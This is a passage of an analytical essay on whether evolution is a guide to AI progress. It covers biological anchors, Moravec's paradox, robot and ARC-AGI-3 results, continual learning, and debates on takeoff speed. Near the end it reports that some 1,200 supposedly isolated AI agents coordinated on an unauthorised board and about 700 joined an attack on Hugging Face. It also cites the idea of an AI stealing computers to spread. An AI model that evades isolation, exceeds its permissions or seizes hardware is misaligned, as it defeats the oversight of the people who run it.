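Suppose engineers used another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s to simulate the environment, a bit less than half of what Cotra's figures require for the animals. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would be about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per square metre. A ten-metre square would get nearly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, more than a typical computer needs to run the video game *Minecraft*. This might be enough for large animals that mostly see and move around. But each worm's surroundings would get only about 4,000 FLOP/s, which is very little for simulating soil, water and chemical signals.

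Engineers may not need to simulate a realistic planet. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They reject using robots in the real world to save computation, because robots can't run faster than real time and some stages of evolution might take them millions of years. Cotra expected the environment to need less computation than the AI system itself, and for a system that learns from text, the environment needs almost none.

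It may be harder to know what the environment should contain. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo concluded that environments that lead to general intelligence may be rare, based on the history of game-playing programs. The programs that excelled at chess, Go and the strategy game *StarCraft* could do little else, even though researchers had once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence and later had similar hopes for the other two games.

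Ngo illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every animal species gets as many neurons as a human, without any extra weight or need for more food. Their bodies stay the same, but their brains can evolve for a hundred million years. He expects nearly all of them to become better at what they already do, and few if any to discover scientific laws. Some would have no use for language, and others could not handle tools. Our ancestors may have needed large groups, long childhoods, nimble fingers and cooperative hunting, perhaps all at once.

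If Ngo is right, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP used in the wrong environment would produce nothing like a person. But this is only his judgment about an imaginary experiment. Other animals provide some support for it, because several clever lineages have not developed science, but those lineages had neither free neurons nor a hundred million years.

The estimates also leave out planets where evolution failed, because the selection effect on our evidence lets us count only the computation on a planet where it succeeded. The human step may have used a tiny share of all neural activity, but if it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, engineers who copied it faithfully would need a million attempts on average. At 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP each, these would take 2 × 10<sup>42</sup> FLOP, more than the entire evolution anchor.

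Unlike a collection of planets, engineers could save their progress. Suppose intelligence requires three unlikely changes in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Only one planet in a billion would complete all three. An engineer could copy each successful population and start every attempt at the next change from there, so about 3,000 attempts would be enough. Saving progress would not help if intelligence depended on a single extremely improbable change, or if nobody could recognise the first two successes before the third made them useful.

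### Does the evolution anchor limit anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety group MIRI, rejected biological anchors altogether in 2021. He argued that AI developers will not do what evolution or the brain did, so knowing how much computation evolution or the brain used is almost no help in estimating how much developers will need. In his view, that depends on what developers know, and a new idea can reduce the requirement by an amount that no one could predict from biological measurements.

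The usual defence of the anchors is that they set limits on AI timelines. Developers can fall back on evolution's method, and if they find a better one, they will need less computation and AI will arrive sooner. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, takes this position in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of biological anchors but still finds them useful.

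The defence is reasonable for the evolution anchor, which Cotra gave little weight as a direct prediction. It is weaker for her overall forecast. She wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her own probabilities at the time, so she was using them as a best guess, not only as a limit. Yudkowsky complains in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy's timelines seemed to centre on her 30-year median.

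Even as an upper limit, the evolution anchor could be too low. It holds only if repeating evolution with about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would probably produce human-level intelligence. This assumes that simulating a suitable environment takes little computation and that the Earth was not unusually lucky. Yudkowsky raises a related problem in his essay. People who don't understand intelligence might waste more computation than biology did, which would make the biological figure too low.

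Cotra's method has held up better since 2021 than Yudkowsky expected. Alexander finds that AI has improved fairly smoothly as developers used more computation and better algorithms, and he sees no new idea so far that would make her way of measuring progress useless. He also credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would arrive earlier than her median. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the computation AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. That may be true, but removing the evolution anchor would not have fixed the error. According to Alexander, the forecast barely changes if one drops the extreme anchors and keeps only the middle one, which starts from the human brain and tasks that take hours or days.

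### The computation behind human text

AI systems have become highly capable with far less computation than the human step used. In February 2026, when Alexander was writing, the best systems could complete some tasks that take people many hours. This supports Yudkowsky's point that developers would not follow evolution's path, and makes the evolution anchor look far too high as a prediction.

It is much weaker evidence that evolution was wasteful, or that the human step was easy, because these systems learn from what people have already written and so get the results of that work without repeating it. About ten billion people have lived in the past century. If each of their brains performed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over 30 years, the total is about 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, ten million times as much as the largest training run. Only a small part of that computation went into writing, so the figure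 overstates how much useful computation the text represents, much as the evolution anchor overstates how much useful computation evolution's search performed.

Text also solves part of Ngo's problem. People wrote it to explain, argue, plan and teach, so a system that learns to predict it has to pick up some of those abilities. Ngo agreed in 2020 that the language model GPT-3 was evidence that the choice of environment mattered less than he had thought. He also accepted that AI, unlike our ancestors, does not have to invent language. But he doubted that text alone could teach a system to reason well. He suggested that an AI might need thousands or millions of examples of scientific theories before it could produce good new ones, and people have not written that many.

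The planets where human-level intelligence never evolved also matter less, since all the training text comes from one where it did. They would matter more if human writing stopped being enough and developers had to evolve new abilities from scratch in simulated worlds.

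## Whether AI had to reach animal abilities first

The history of AI is a rough test of the evolutionary argument. Brooks inferred from the timeline of life that moving and sensing were the hard part of intelligence and that reason was simple to add. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would nearly understand a human. If they are right, and the same things are hard for engineers as for evolution, machines should match animals first and people soon afterwards.

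Robots still can't do much of what a squirrel does, which fits the claim that animal abilities are hard. But AI systems learned to write, program and prove new theorems without animal abilities to build on.

### Moravec's paradox

Early AI programs were good at things that people find difficult. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. More than 20 years later, Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to travel 20 metres around obstacles, because it stopped after every metre while a computer analysed its camera's pictures. In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that programmers could hardly give them a one-year-old's skills in seeing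 and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far less time to improve abstract thought than sight and movement. People also don't notice how much work the older abilities involve. A chess player feels the effort of choosing a move, but not the effort of recognising a knight and picking it up.

Language doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a recent ability, so it should have been about as easy for computers as checkers, but they were bad at it for some 60 years. Sight is ancient, yet computers improved at it years before they could converse fluently. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the error rate in the main image-recognition contest to about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry.

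A simpler explanation is that early programs did well at tasks people could write exact rules for, such as logic and checkers, and badly at seeing, walking and talking, where nobody could write such rules. Neural networks removed the need for written rules by learning from examples. Progress then depended on where developers could find enough examples, and the internet held far more examples of writing than of finger movements.

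### Mathematics and programming

By late 2026 AI systems were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* (2026).

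Programming has advanced in a similar way. Mowshowitz also reports that a group spent six days using ChatGPT to find a chain of flaws that let them break into the Chrome browser, and claimed a $250,000 reward. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol on its own carried out the final stages of training for Luna, another model in the same family. These examples come from companies and users who had reason to publicise successes, and they don't show how often similar attempts fail.

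These results are far beyond any animal, though they do not amount to human-level intelligence, because solving problems that people have posed is only part of building up science and technology. Engineers still cannot build a machine with all of a squirrel's abilities, so AI did not have to match animals before it could produce these results.

### Robots

Walking has turned out to be easier for robots than using hands. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers. It had learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. Getting a humanoid to coordinate its legs, arms and fingers is harder. Google DeepMind was still working on it in July 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a system for controlling the whole body.

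DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. If that figure refers to single brackets, a robot handling one a minute would fail more than twice an hour.

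The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* (2026) quotes two DeepMind managers on what remains difficult. Kanishka Rao expected the last 4% to be hard to eliminate, and Carolina Parada explained that developers have to choose between high accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things.

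DeepMind tested the system in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so a 100% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%.

Robots already have some manual skills that no animal has, such as tying bows and using a pipette. But a squirrel can climb a tree it has never seen, in wind and rain, and find a way into a new bird feeder. The factory robot did one repetitive job, and the chief executive of the company that makes it said the company's models had improved a great deal during a few weeks of additional training. Robots now lag behind animals mostly in reliability and in the range of things they can do, rather than in any single movement.

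### Tests borrowed from animal research

Researchers can also compare AI systems with animals by giving them similar problems. Animal-AI, which Matthew Crosby and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a simulated arena in which a program controls a simple body that must collect food and avoid danger. Many of its tests copy laboratory experiments on animals. In some, food rolls out of sight behind a wall and the program has to keep looking for it. In others, the program has to move away from food to get around a barrier, or push an object to bring food within reach.

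Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs entered in an Animal-AI competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, remember hidden food or work out where it must be by ruling out other places.

In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tried language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a selection of these tests. The models received pictures of the arena and wrote commands to move the body. They completed some of the tasks without special training, but the children from the earlier study did better.

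No animals took the tests in the arena, so the scores cannot show whether a program had reached the level of a crow. The results may also be out of date, because the models are more than two years old and newer ones have improved very quickly on another test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that people with no previous experience solved all 135 games. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of a person's moves to the system's, so a system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. A system gets no extra credit for using fewer moves than the person.

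When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.37%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Alberto found it strange that a system able to work on open mathematical problems did so badly at games that most people soon understand. This looked like a new form of Moravec's paradox. But the gap narrowed within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

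Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scores for several settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers:

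| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with maximum reasoning and no adapter. Most of its shortfall in the Standard harness therefore came from limits on what it could remember, rather than from an inability to work out the rules.

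The right figure depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who played the games kept their memories between moves, as an animal would, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing AI with people or animals. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts such settings if they are available to all customers and nobody developed them for these games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

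With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying every possible move. ARC Prize had expected that people would still learn from fewer attempts than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and used it to plan several moves ahead.

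ARC Prize says that this result doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles once the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Astra may be different from Opus 5.

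Even so, the general claim that AI cannot learn in a new environment without instructions is no longer plausible. But what Astra learned from a game stayed in its notes and working memory, and its weights, or parameters, did not change.

### Learning during use

Animals do not have this separation between training and use. Patel remarked in his interview with Sutton that all mammals seem to keep learning throughout life, while AI systems don't. He also said that AI can solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do.

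Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton complains that companies claim expert-level ability for models that stop learning when people begin to use them. Javed mentions Cursor as a partial exception, because the company uses data from its many users to update the model that suggests code in its editor. But this method needs large batches of data, so it can't teach one person's copy something that only that person cares about.

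Updating a model from a single stream of experience is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which changes that help with a new example damage what the network learned earlier. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed and have the network learn those speeds too, so that most weights hardly change on a new example. He would also keep adding units with random weights, so that the network always has new ones to learn with.

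Published evidence covers only part of this plan. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that ordinary networks gradually become worse at learning over a long series of new tasks, and that regularly replacing little-used units with new ones prevents this. Losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting old knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the two parts of Sutton's proposed solution work together in a system the size of a leading language model.

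### Ghosts instead of animals

AI need not gain abilities in the order in which they evolved if, as Karpathy points out, developers are not rerunning evolution. In the interview with Patel, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy calls systems trained to imitate people "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. They start from a different point in the range of possible minds, but he thinks developers can and should make them more like animals over time.

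Karpathy also disputes Sutton's picture of animals. A zebra can run after its mother soon after birth, so it can't have learned to run mainly by trial and error. Evolution must have built in most of the ability. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy argues that animals depend on a much longer process of learning by evolution, and he doubts that they use reinforcement learning for tasks that require intelligence. On this view, training on human text gives a language model a crude substitute for what evolution gave the zebra.

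Karpathy's account explains why AI could become good at mathematics before robots could handle objects reliably. It predicts that AI will remain uneven, with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that does not match any animal's. But it would fit almost any order of progress, so the failure of the evolutionary prediction supports it only modestly.

The results of 2026 also make "imitation" a less complete description of how AI systems work. Astra could not have copied a solution to a mathematical problem that nobody had solved, or the moves for a game that its developers had not seen. Companies now train their models heavily with rewards for correct answers as well as on human text, so "imitation" may describe the models' early abilities better than their later ones.

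### Sutton's case for experience

Sutton agrees that language models differ from animals, but considers this a defect. In his interview with Patel, he argued that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also argued that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another, so they cannot learn from experience that they were wrong. He expected systems that learn by acting and seeing the results to eventually surpass language models, just as programs that relied on learning and computing power surpassed earlier ones built on human knowledge.

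In 2026 he gave language models more credit, calling them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language. He put language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence, up from the small veneer he had described a year earlier, but objected to treating that part as the whole. He also thought relying on artificial training data was a big mistake, because the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. A system that meets unexpected situations has to keep learning, however much its developers taught it beforehand.

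Sutton thinks the most important ability AI lacks is learning how the world works and then planning with that knowledge. Programs can plan in chess or Go because people supply the rules, and he puts mathematics in the same category. He says the field has no real examples of a system that learns a model of the world for itself and plans with it, though he allows that someone might name an exception. One candidate is MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind program that learned to play Go and Atari games by building its own model of how they worked. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system does this with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself.

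Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against both versions. Astra had to discover the games' rules, expressed them in its own notation, and used them to plan. Sutton could fairly reply that the games are tiny compared with the real world and that Astra's weights never changed. But he would then have to drop the claim that language models cannot learn from what happens to them, and claim only that they cannot retain what they learn or learn on a large scale.

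The mathematical results also weaken an objection Sutton made to Patel. Patel had suggested that a model could get a reasonable start from imitation and then improve through trial and error. Sutton disagreed because he expected developers to become locked into methods that depend on human knowledge. So far, starting with human text and then rewarding correct answers has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It has not yet worked as well where checking is slow or expensive, as in most laboratory science.

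Sutton predicts that systems with fixed weights will run into limits and that a continual learner will overtake them. He hopes to have much better methods for continual learning within a couple of years. Javed thinks that in five to ten years a continual learner could have a trillion parameters and run on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. He warns, however, that the new methods will perform worse than existing ones at first. Poor early results from Oak Lab would therefore be weak evidence against Sutton's prediction, which could take many years to test.

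### LeCun's cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan, and that the leading AI systems of the time had none of these. He also often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without practising first.

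LeCun blames the training data, arguing that text is too poor a source to teach a machine how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that AI should learn to predict what happens in video, ignoring unpredictable details.

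The calculation shows that children receive plenty of data, but not that they need all of it. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence, although they have touch and hearing. Much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, so there is probably less to learn from a byte of video than from a byte of text.

Sutton's remedy centres on reward and action, while LeCun expects most learning to come from watching. Both predict that systems trained mainly on text will fail when they have to deal with the physical world. The robot results do not refute that prediction, because even a successful factory trial falls far short of a cat's agility or a ten-year-old's usefulness in a kitchen. But LeCun's list also included reasoning and planning, and the results in mathematics and unfamiliar games are strong evidence that AI could develop these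 abilities before it had a cat's physical skills.

### Inheriting the products of the human step

Another explanation is that human text let AI acquire what the evolutionary step to human intelligence produced without repeating that step. Patel's discussion of Henrich suggests this. If people become capable mainly by learning what earlier generations discovered, a machine that learns from a large part of the written record acquires the same knowledge without needing a childhood, hands or a group of hunters to learn from.

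This would explain which abilities arrived early. People have written enormous amounts of mathematics and code, usually with the reasoning set out, but almost nothing useful about how to move the muscles of the hand, because they don't know how they do it. Sutton similarly says that someone can tell him the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell him which muscles to move to pronounce it. He uses this to argue that animals don't learn from examples. It also suggests why a machine that learns from human examples would be better at geography than at picking up brackets.

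If inheritance is the main explanation, progress in robotics should depend on finding a substitute for the missing record, such as recordings of people controlling robots, video or realistic simulation. Language models may help provide that substitute. DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene and to investigate why the robot failed at tasks. In the factory trial, one model kept track of the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands. Engineers are thus using language models to help machines learn to move, although in evolution movement came before language.

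A strict version of this view would also predict that AI will stop near the limits of what people already know. AI systems solved open problems in 2026, which counts against that prediction. But mathematics may be a special case, because a proof can be checked without an experiment. The evidence against this view would be stronger if AI made major discoveries in fields where people have written little and progress depends on physical skill.

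These results don't show whether the human step was hard for evolution, because the systems all started with human writing. AlphaZero comes closest to a fresh start. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with no examples of human play. But people still gave it the rules, and it learned only those games. A better test would be a machine that began without human knowledge, learned from experience in a rich world and developed its own science. Oak Lab would probably not provide that test even if it succeeded, since Javed wants its systems to learn partly from contact with human culture.

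## What the gap between apes and humans implies for the speed of AI progress

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans control the planet. If a modest change to a brain made that much difference, a modest advance in AI might carry machines from well below human ability to well above it before anyone could react. "Takeoff" is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. They have argued since 2008 about whether the human example is a reason to expect a sudden takeoff.

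How fast an AI takeoff would be is a separate question from how hard human-level AI is to reach. A takeoff could be sudden even if it follows a century of slow work, or gradual even if it begins next year.

### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI takeoff on a blog in late 2008. MIRI published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

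Yudkowsky made part of his case through a conversation between two imaginary observers who have watched the Earth for billions of years without seeing an intelligent being. One predicts that the new "hominids" will design complex machines within centuries. The other replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at anything hominids can do. The sceptic sounds sensible but is completely wrong. However, Yudkowsky chose the only species for which the prediction came true, and the sceptic would have been right about all the others.

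Yudkowsky wrote that the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold", a point at which a few last changes turn a fairly good mind into a vastly better one. He thought the evidence was weak because several million years is long enough for many changes. Humans could therefore be the result of a long series of improvements, each of which made the next more valuable. He also allowed that the pattern might not apply to AI. If the decisive change was in motivation, for example if our ancestors became more curious, AI might be capable earlier than evolution suggests and show no jump.

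He also argued from brain size. By his figures, hominin brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and the growth seemed to keep bringing benefits. He concluded that extra processing power does not bring steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. An AI that rented or stole computers could spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He added that four chimpanzees together do not match one human, so a single larger mind may be worth far more than a group of smaller ones with the same total brain size.

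Hanson answered that useful genes could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so the whole advantage stayed in one species. Inventions, however, spread among people by imitation and trade, and he asked what would stop improvements in one AI from spreading to others in the same way. He also compared Yudkowsky's imagined AI project with the team of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never became dominant. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

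Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because a computer mouse does not change its user's brain. Hanson wrote that he could not follow the argument from chimpanzee brains. He accepted that evolution had left room for better designs, but did not think this showed that anyone could find many of them quickly.

Part of the disagreement was about who would benefit. In the evolutionary example, humans made a large advance and kept it to themselves, but a large advance in AI could be shared. Yudkowsky's timescale was also less extreme than Hanson sometimes implied, since Yudkowsky said a two-year takeoff would still support his argument.

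### Rising returns on brain size

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a more careful version of the argument from brain size. Natural selection should stop enlarging a brain once the benefits of further growth no longer outweigh the drawbacks. Hominin brains kept growing, so that stopping point must have kept moving. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of a larger brain was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. He warns against treating brain size as a direct measure of how intelligence grows with scale.

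However, the stopping point could have moved for other reasons. Better food would have made it easier to meet the energy needs of brain tissue. On Henrich's account, extra brain tissue became more valuable because there was more culture to learn, in which case the growing benefit came from other people's knowledge. The benefit is also measured in survival and reproduction, so it might rise steeply while the ability to reason improved only a little.

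Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the comparison with chimpanzees in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI could cross a similar threshold and that nobody knows where it is.

### Eight months

People often turn the comparison into a date. Suppose that scale alone separates humans from chimpanzees, and that an AI at the level of a chimpanzee needs three times as much training computation to reach the level of a human. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the time t, in years, that a threefold increase takes is given by

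5<sup>t</sup> = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68.

That is about eight months. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Increase needed | Growth per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total neurons matter | 3 times | 5 times | 8 months |
| Only cortical neurons matter | 2.3 times | 5 times | 6 months |
| A network three times as large also needs three times as much training data | 9 times | 5 times | 16 months |
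| Better algorithms count as extra computation | 3 times | 10.7 times | Under 6 months |
| Growth in computation slows to a doubling each year | 3 times | 2 times | 19 months |

The basic version assumes that each neuron corresponds to a fixed amount of training computation, a rate nobody has established, and that the larger brain learns for the same length of time. Training computation depends on the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the best results by increasing both in equal proportion. A network three times as large then needs about nine times the computation. Human children take longer to grow up than young chimpanzees, so a fair comparison would probably allow for some extra learning.

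The most doubtful assumption is that the AI's design improves with scale as the ape brain did, since elephants have more neurons than humans but have not developed science.

The calculation therefore shows when computation will triple, but not what the increase will achieve. At fivefold growth a year, training computation tripled about seven times between 2020 and 2025. AI improved enormously, but no single tripling took it from something like an ape to something like a person. If there is a threshold, most triplings do not cross it, and we cannot tell from the evolutionary comparison which one will.

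### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most influential answer to the argument from chimpanzees in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because their ancestors gained little by being good at it. Selection favours traits that help individuals leave more offspring, and an ape that passes on knowledge mostly helps others. Once the relevant abilities began to matter for survival, they could improve quickly. The result looks like a jump when measured by technology, but the trait that selection was favouring may have changed smoothly.

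Unlike evolution, AI developers try to make every system useful. A company with a system at the chimpanzee's stage would have spent years making it as good as possible at paid work. Christiano therefore expects AI somewhat below human level to arrive first and to do much of what human-level AI could do.

His idea of a slow takeoff is still very fast. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with around 3% in recent decades.

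In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo thought this reply depended on two claims. The first is that fairly simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so evolution could have produced this improvement gradually if it had been selecting for culture. The second is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He gave the first claim 50% confidence and the second 30%.

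He doubted the claim about chimpanzees partly because of a calculation about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations. That is 10 generations when p is 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying ability could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if selection had favoured culture from the start. One commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish may become teachable long before building a house does, so the total number of skills could rise gradually even though each one appears suddenly.

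Ngo gave 40% to the possibility that culture wasn't much use to other animals until they had better memories, better social skills or larger groups. He gave 45% to Christiano's type of explanation, in which culture would have helped but selection for it was weak. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that culture needs complicated new abilities that take a long time to evolve.

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano would expect much steadier progress than our ancestors made, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Christiano and gave the example of a hypothetical student who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. The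 student learns algebra unusually fast, so his ability in it seems to jump, but only because he had been working on something else.

Shah's analogy explains how a jump could happen without any threshold in the structure of minds, but it does not show that our ancestors' jump happened this way. Stone tools suggest that brains grew for a long time before culture clearly accumulated. This fits Christiano's account, but it would also fit a threshold in the ability to copy.

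Ngo's other doubt has some recent support. He expected people to overlook important improvements for long periods, so that progress would jump when someone noticed them. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 after a change to the surrounding software let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. However, developers found this improvement within months of the test's release. The kind of jump Ngo had in mind would require a more important oversight that lasted much longer.

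### Pope's reply

Pope accepts that humans had a sudden takeoff and attributes it to culture, which saved some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost at death. In a 20-year generation, a brain making two small learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion, while natural selection makes one change to the genes. If culture saved even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it would preserve over 100,000 updates per generation. Culture could then advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

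On this view, the jump came from using much learning that had previously been wasted. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste. To recreate it, developers would have to use billions of times as much computation to train individual systems as to improve their design, then delete each system soon after training. Instead, they use most of their computation to train a single large network, which they keep.

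Developers do often train new models from scratch, but this wastes little because each one uses so much more computation than the last. If training computation grows fivefold from one model to the next, all the earlier models together used

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

as much as the newest one. Recovering all of it would add only 25%.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, which could happen if AI sped up AI research or collected new data for itself much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the beginning of human culture, and easier to study in advance, because developers can test weaker forms of it on existing systems.

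His argument covers what a model learns in training. It is weaker for what a model learns while people use it, most of which is still lost. Karpathy similarly complained in his interview with Patel that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Patel made a rough comparison of the two kinds of learning. One version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training text (a token is a word or part of one). Its temporary memory takes up 320 kilobytes for each token it is currently reading, 35 million times as much. Much of that memory is probably redundant, so the ratio exaggerates how much learning is lost. Even so, a deployed model that works out how a company's software behaves and then forgets it is more like the animals in Pope's argument than the humans. If developers solved continual learning, millions of copies of a model might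 begin to pool what they learned, which could be a large and fairly sudden gain.

Karpathy also told Patel that language models have no culture of their own. No model writes books for other models to learn from, as people do for one another. If he is right, AI has learned from human culture but has not yet started to build its own, the process that made human progress accelerate.

By 2026 this was only partly true, because some AI agents had shown that they could share discoveries and work as a group without people arranging it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. According to its August report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

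A few days of shared notes are far from cumulative culture, though AI systems do pass some things on. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and some of that code helps build later models. But engineers choose what goes into the next model, so it is hard to tell how much of the accumulation is due to the AI and how much to the company.

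### When evolution is a sound guide

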